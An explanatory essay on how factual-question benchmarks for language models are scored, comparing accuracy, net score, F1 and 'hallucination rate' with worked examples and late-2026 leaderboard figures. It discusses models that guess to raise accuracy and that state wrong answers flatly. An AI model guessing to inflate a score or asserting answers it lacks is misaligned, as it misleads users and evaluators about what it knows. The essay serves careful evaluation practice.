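Developers usually report a model's score on a set of factual questions as evidence that it has improved. A higher score may mean that the model has stored more facts, recalls them better or guesses more often. Error counts are just as ambiguous, since a model can avoid errors by knowing the answers, looking them up or declining to answer.

### Two models that know the same 40 answers

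Suppose two models can each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One declines to answer the remaining 60, while the other guesses and gets 6 right and 54 wrong.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 46% |
| Right answers minus wrong ones | 40 | −8 |
| Errors as a share of the 60 unknown answers | 0% | 90% |
| Errors as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 0% | 100% |
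| F1 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The guessing model ranks first on accuracy although it knows no more than the cautious model, so scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. The cautious model ranks first on every other measure.

A diagnosis needs the 90% rate, but researchers can calculate it only in an invented example, because nobody knows which answers a real model lacks. Benchmarks therefore divide the errors by all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. That total excludes the six lucky guesses, so the rate becomes 54 out of 54. By this measure, any model that attempts every question and gives only right or wrong answers scores 100%, even if it makes only one error.

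F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, the share of right answers among those the model gave. With $c$ right answers, $m$ attempts and $n$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n+m}$$

Two benchmarks can both penalise errors and still reward different amounts of guessing. One more guess raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1 score, so the cautious model would gain from any guess with a better than 29% chance of being right. If the score is right answers minus wrong answers, a guess raises it on average only when that chance is above 50%.

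### What three benchmarks measure

SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short questions that Haas and colleagues at Google selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA and corrected. Most concern obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues cite a question about which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Models answer without search, and the main score is F1.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

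A revised version in October 2026 dropped the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares scores on the published questions with scores on the private ones. Across 86 models, the correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. If developers had trained their models on the published questions, scores on those should have been noticeably higher than on the private ones.

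The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of errors among all questions not answered correctly. Responses are graded as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, with no record of whether the model hedged, so the rate measures wrong answers in general, not overstatement. A model that suggests Portland as a possibility and one that states it flatly could both be graded "incorrect".

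Google's FACTS suite combines four tests, only one of which uses closed-book questions. The others test answers with a search tool, answers about images, and faithfulness to a supplied document. A model's overall score can therefore rise because the model searches better, without any change in what its parameters hold. Only the closed-book score is relevant to a claim about a model's knowledge.

### Leading models in late 2026

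The published AA-Omniscience figures often leave out the share of wrong answers, but two of them are enough to work it out. If $R$ is the percentage right, $N$ the net score and $h$ the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

$$R = \frac{N + 100h}{1 + h}$$

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. It therefore got about 59% of the questions right, or (54 + 11)/1.11, and about 5% wrong, or 59 − 54. The table gives the same breakdown for other models. Most of the wrong and declined shares are calculated this way from rounded figures, so rows may not add up to 100%.

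| Model | Version and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1, September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1, early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
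| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, early 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | About 90% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the November board but also a high hallucination rate, 69%. Both can be true because the hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, about a third of the total. Across all the questions, it gave a wrong answer to about 22 in 100.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mistakenly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

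Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon per 100 questions, and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. It is unclear whether Fable also has more knowledge, because Carbon might have correctly answered some of the questions it left unanswered, and some of Fable's right answers may be lucky guesses. Telling both models to answer every question would allow a fairer comparison.

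Models that decline many questions can have the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the November board, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three and therefore at most 46, so it got no more than about 49% of the questions right. It must have declined or only partly answered about half the questions or more. On the September board of Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, so it probably knows few of the answers and declines nearly all the other questions. Kalai and colleagues explain in a post for OpenAI why declining can be easy for a small model. If it knows no Māori, it can decline every question in that language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to judge each answer.

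On AA-Omniscience, Carbon had the best net score and stood out for making few errors while still answering most of the questions, but Argon had both a lower hallucination rate and fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. These results complicate the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026), which described Carbon as "the least likely to hallucinate" according to benchmarks.

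A net score alone can't show whether a model is knowledgeable or cautious. GPT-6 Astra led the September board with 44, which could mean it answered 44% of questions correctly and none incorrectly, or about 65% correctly and 21% incorrectly. Its accuracy was outside the top three, which rules out an accuracy much above 65%.

Small differences in score deserve little weight. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June 2026, but its September figures work out to 43. Between those dates, it replaced the model that checks answers, which may account for part of the change. The scores also describe products rather than single models. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a question sent to Fable 5, its service sometimes passes the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across all of Artificial Analysis' tests, mostly on scientific questions,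 including some from AA-Omniscience.

### Why errors fall

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 20. A new version gets only 20 wrong. If it still gets about 40 right and now declines 40, it has become more cautious. If it gets 60 right and declines 20, it may have stored more facts, got better at recalling them or gained a search tool. Repeating the test with search turned off would show how much the search tool helped. Telling new facts from better recall requires more than accuracy scores. It takes the tests that give the model source text, cues or a chance to think before answering.

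In an OpenAI post, Kalai and colleagues write that GPT-5 has "significantly fewer hallucinations" than earlier models, especially when reasoning. Their figures compare a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with o4-mini on SimpleQA. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers (26% against 75%) and declined far more questions (52% against 1%), but its accuracy was slightly lower (22% against 24%). The later test of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern. The data support the claim that the newer model makes fewer false statements, but not that it knows more.

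Google's update from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar effect. On Artificial Analysis's early-2026 board, the net score rose from 16 to 33 while accuracy went from 56% to 55%. The 17-point gain therefore came almost entirely from fewer wrong answers, and nearly all of those questions moved into the "declined or partly right" column. The newer model may still have learned something. A model that declines more usually loses some right answers too, so the loss of only one point could mean that it declined almost only questions it would have got wrong, or that new knowledge made up for the losses.

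Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results on two kinds of error for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same September 2026 model with different safeguards. In an automated audit of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", that is, to invent material it had not received. On closed-book questions, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. The audit result concerns invented inputs, so it does not show that the model makes fewer factual errors.

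Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same tradeoff in the public versions. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and was 1.8 points more accurate than Fable 5. The share of questions it answered incorrectly also rose by a calculated 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. Fable 5.1 may have learned more facts, or it may have guessed more often and been right on half of the additional guesses.

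A model's net score and its hallucination rate can rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. If Opus 4.8 got half of the questions right, Opus 5 must have got about 59% right, and its wrong answers rose only from 18% to 20% of all questions. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and it rose sharply mainly because there were fewer of these and the model attempted more of them.

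Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more, not from models better recognising what they don't know. The Opus results fit this, and so does Fable 5's 7-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in June, which Artificial Analysis attributed mainly to higher accuracy. The two Gemini 3 models and OpenAI's smaller models don't fit it. On SimpleQA Verified, Yona and colleagues found that no model combined high accuracy with high attempted accuracy, and that models with fewer errors achieved this by declining many questions. Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer to that combination on AA-Omniscience. About 93% of its definite answers were right, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it answered more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The last comparison is across two versions of the benchmark, but that alone is unlikely to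 explain such a large difference. Better recognition of what they don't know now seems to be a real part of models' progress, although Carbon still leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

Search can reduce errors by more than either added knowledge or less overstatement. Kalai and colleagues mention that some models reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA. In their later test without search, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached only 71%, so the near-perfect scores very probably involved looking up answers. Those scores are good evidence of how accurate a product is when it can search, but they provide almost no evidence of what its model has stored.

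### One fact, three verdicts

Saying that a model "knows" a fact can overstate a result even when the numbers behind it are correct. Suppose Brenda Johnston was born in Tacoma and researchers gave one small model three of the tests described in earlier sections.

| Result | Verdict under the test's own rule | What the result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Six attempts at the ordinary question all give wrong cities | Lacking (*HACK*) | The model rarely or never produces "Tacoma" with this prompt and temperature |
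| With the opening of her biography in the prompt, most attempts give Tacoma | Stored (WikiProfile) | The model can produce "Tacoma" in this context, from memory or by using clues in the text |
| A probe ranks Tacoma above 20 other cities | Perfectly known, with $K = 1$ (*Inside-Out*) | The activations contain information that favours Tacoma over these 20 cities |

The results are consistent with each other and suggest that the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it. A headline saying that the model "doesn't know" the fact would leave out that it is stored, and users who read that the model "knows" it would wrongly expect the right answer.

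Each result is also weak evidence without a control. If the model answers "Tacoma" after the biography of a different woman from the same part of Washington state, it was probably guessing from the region. The probe had a 1 in 21 chance of ranking Tacoma first by luck. In a study of 1,000 facts with 21 candidates each, a probe that scored answers at random would rank about 48 of the right answers first. A high average over many facts is therefore much stronger evidence than a single first place, provided the probe isn't picking up some proxy.

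The score for a whole benchmark also depends on what counts as knowing a fact. In Calderon and colleagues' results on WikiProfile, GPT-5 can be said to "know" 62% of the facts if it must answer without thinking, 83% if it is allowed to think, and 95% if it only has to produce the fact when given source text. Even a correct answer to an ordinary question may be a guess based on the subject's name.

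### "The model knows what it doesn't know"

The claim that a model recognises its own gaps is harder to support, because it can refer to what the model does, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or what information its activations contain. Suppose the model has never stored Johnston's birthplace and replies "I don't know". This shows only that it declined this question under this prompt, since it might also decline questions about people whose birthplaces it has stored. To show that it recognises its gaps, researchers need to ask both kinds of question and find that it declines the unknown ones much more often.

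A probe that detects the unfamiliar name shows that the model's activations contain a warning sign. If the model answers "Portland" anyway, it didn't use that sign. Good calibration shows only that the model's confidence reflects how often it is wrong, not which answers are wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* offers a useful way to separate some of these meanings. Its 3,000 questions are ones the tested models are not expected to be able to answer. If a model gives $CC$ unhedged right answers and $CW$ unhedged wrong ones to $n$ questions, two of the scores are

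$$\text{restraint} = 1 - \frac{CC + CW}{n}, \qquad \text{avoidance of false claims} = 1 - \frac{CW}{n}$$

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gives 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones without hedging, and hedges or declines the rest. Its restraint is 0.70, but its avoidance of false claims is 0.90, because only restraint counts unhedged right answers against it. A quarter of the questions concern obscure but true facts, some of which a model may know, and stating one of them correctly lowers its restraint. A model that declined every question would get 1.0 on both scores. The study also checked whether models could find answers in a supplied document, and nearly all did, but this didn't test whether they would withhold facts stored in their parameters.

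The third score measures how well a model's confidence ratings match its accuracy when it answers without a hedge. Across 14 models, this score did not reliably rise or fall with restraint, though 14 models are too few to rule out a link. Gemma 4 31B, for example, does better than GPT-5.4-mini on restraint but worse on the third score. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, and on its own it doesn't show which of the two skills a model has.

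### What a report should state

A reader can check a claim about a model's knowledge if the report gives:

- the test, including the prompt, the direction of the question, the grading rule, and whether the model could search or think first;
- the threshold for counting a fact as known, such as six right answers out of six, and any confidence threshold given to the model for answering;
- the attempt rate, alongside the shares of all questions answered rightly and wrongly;
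- the model's intrinsic confidence in its wrong answers, with the number of samples and the temperature if it comes from repeated answers;
- the expressed confidence of those same answers, so that a hedged guess doesn't count as a flat assertion.
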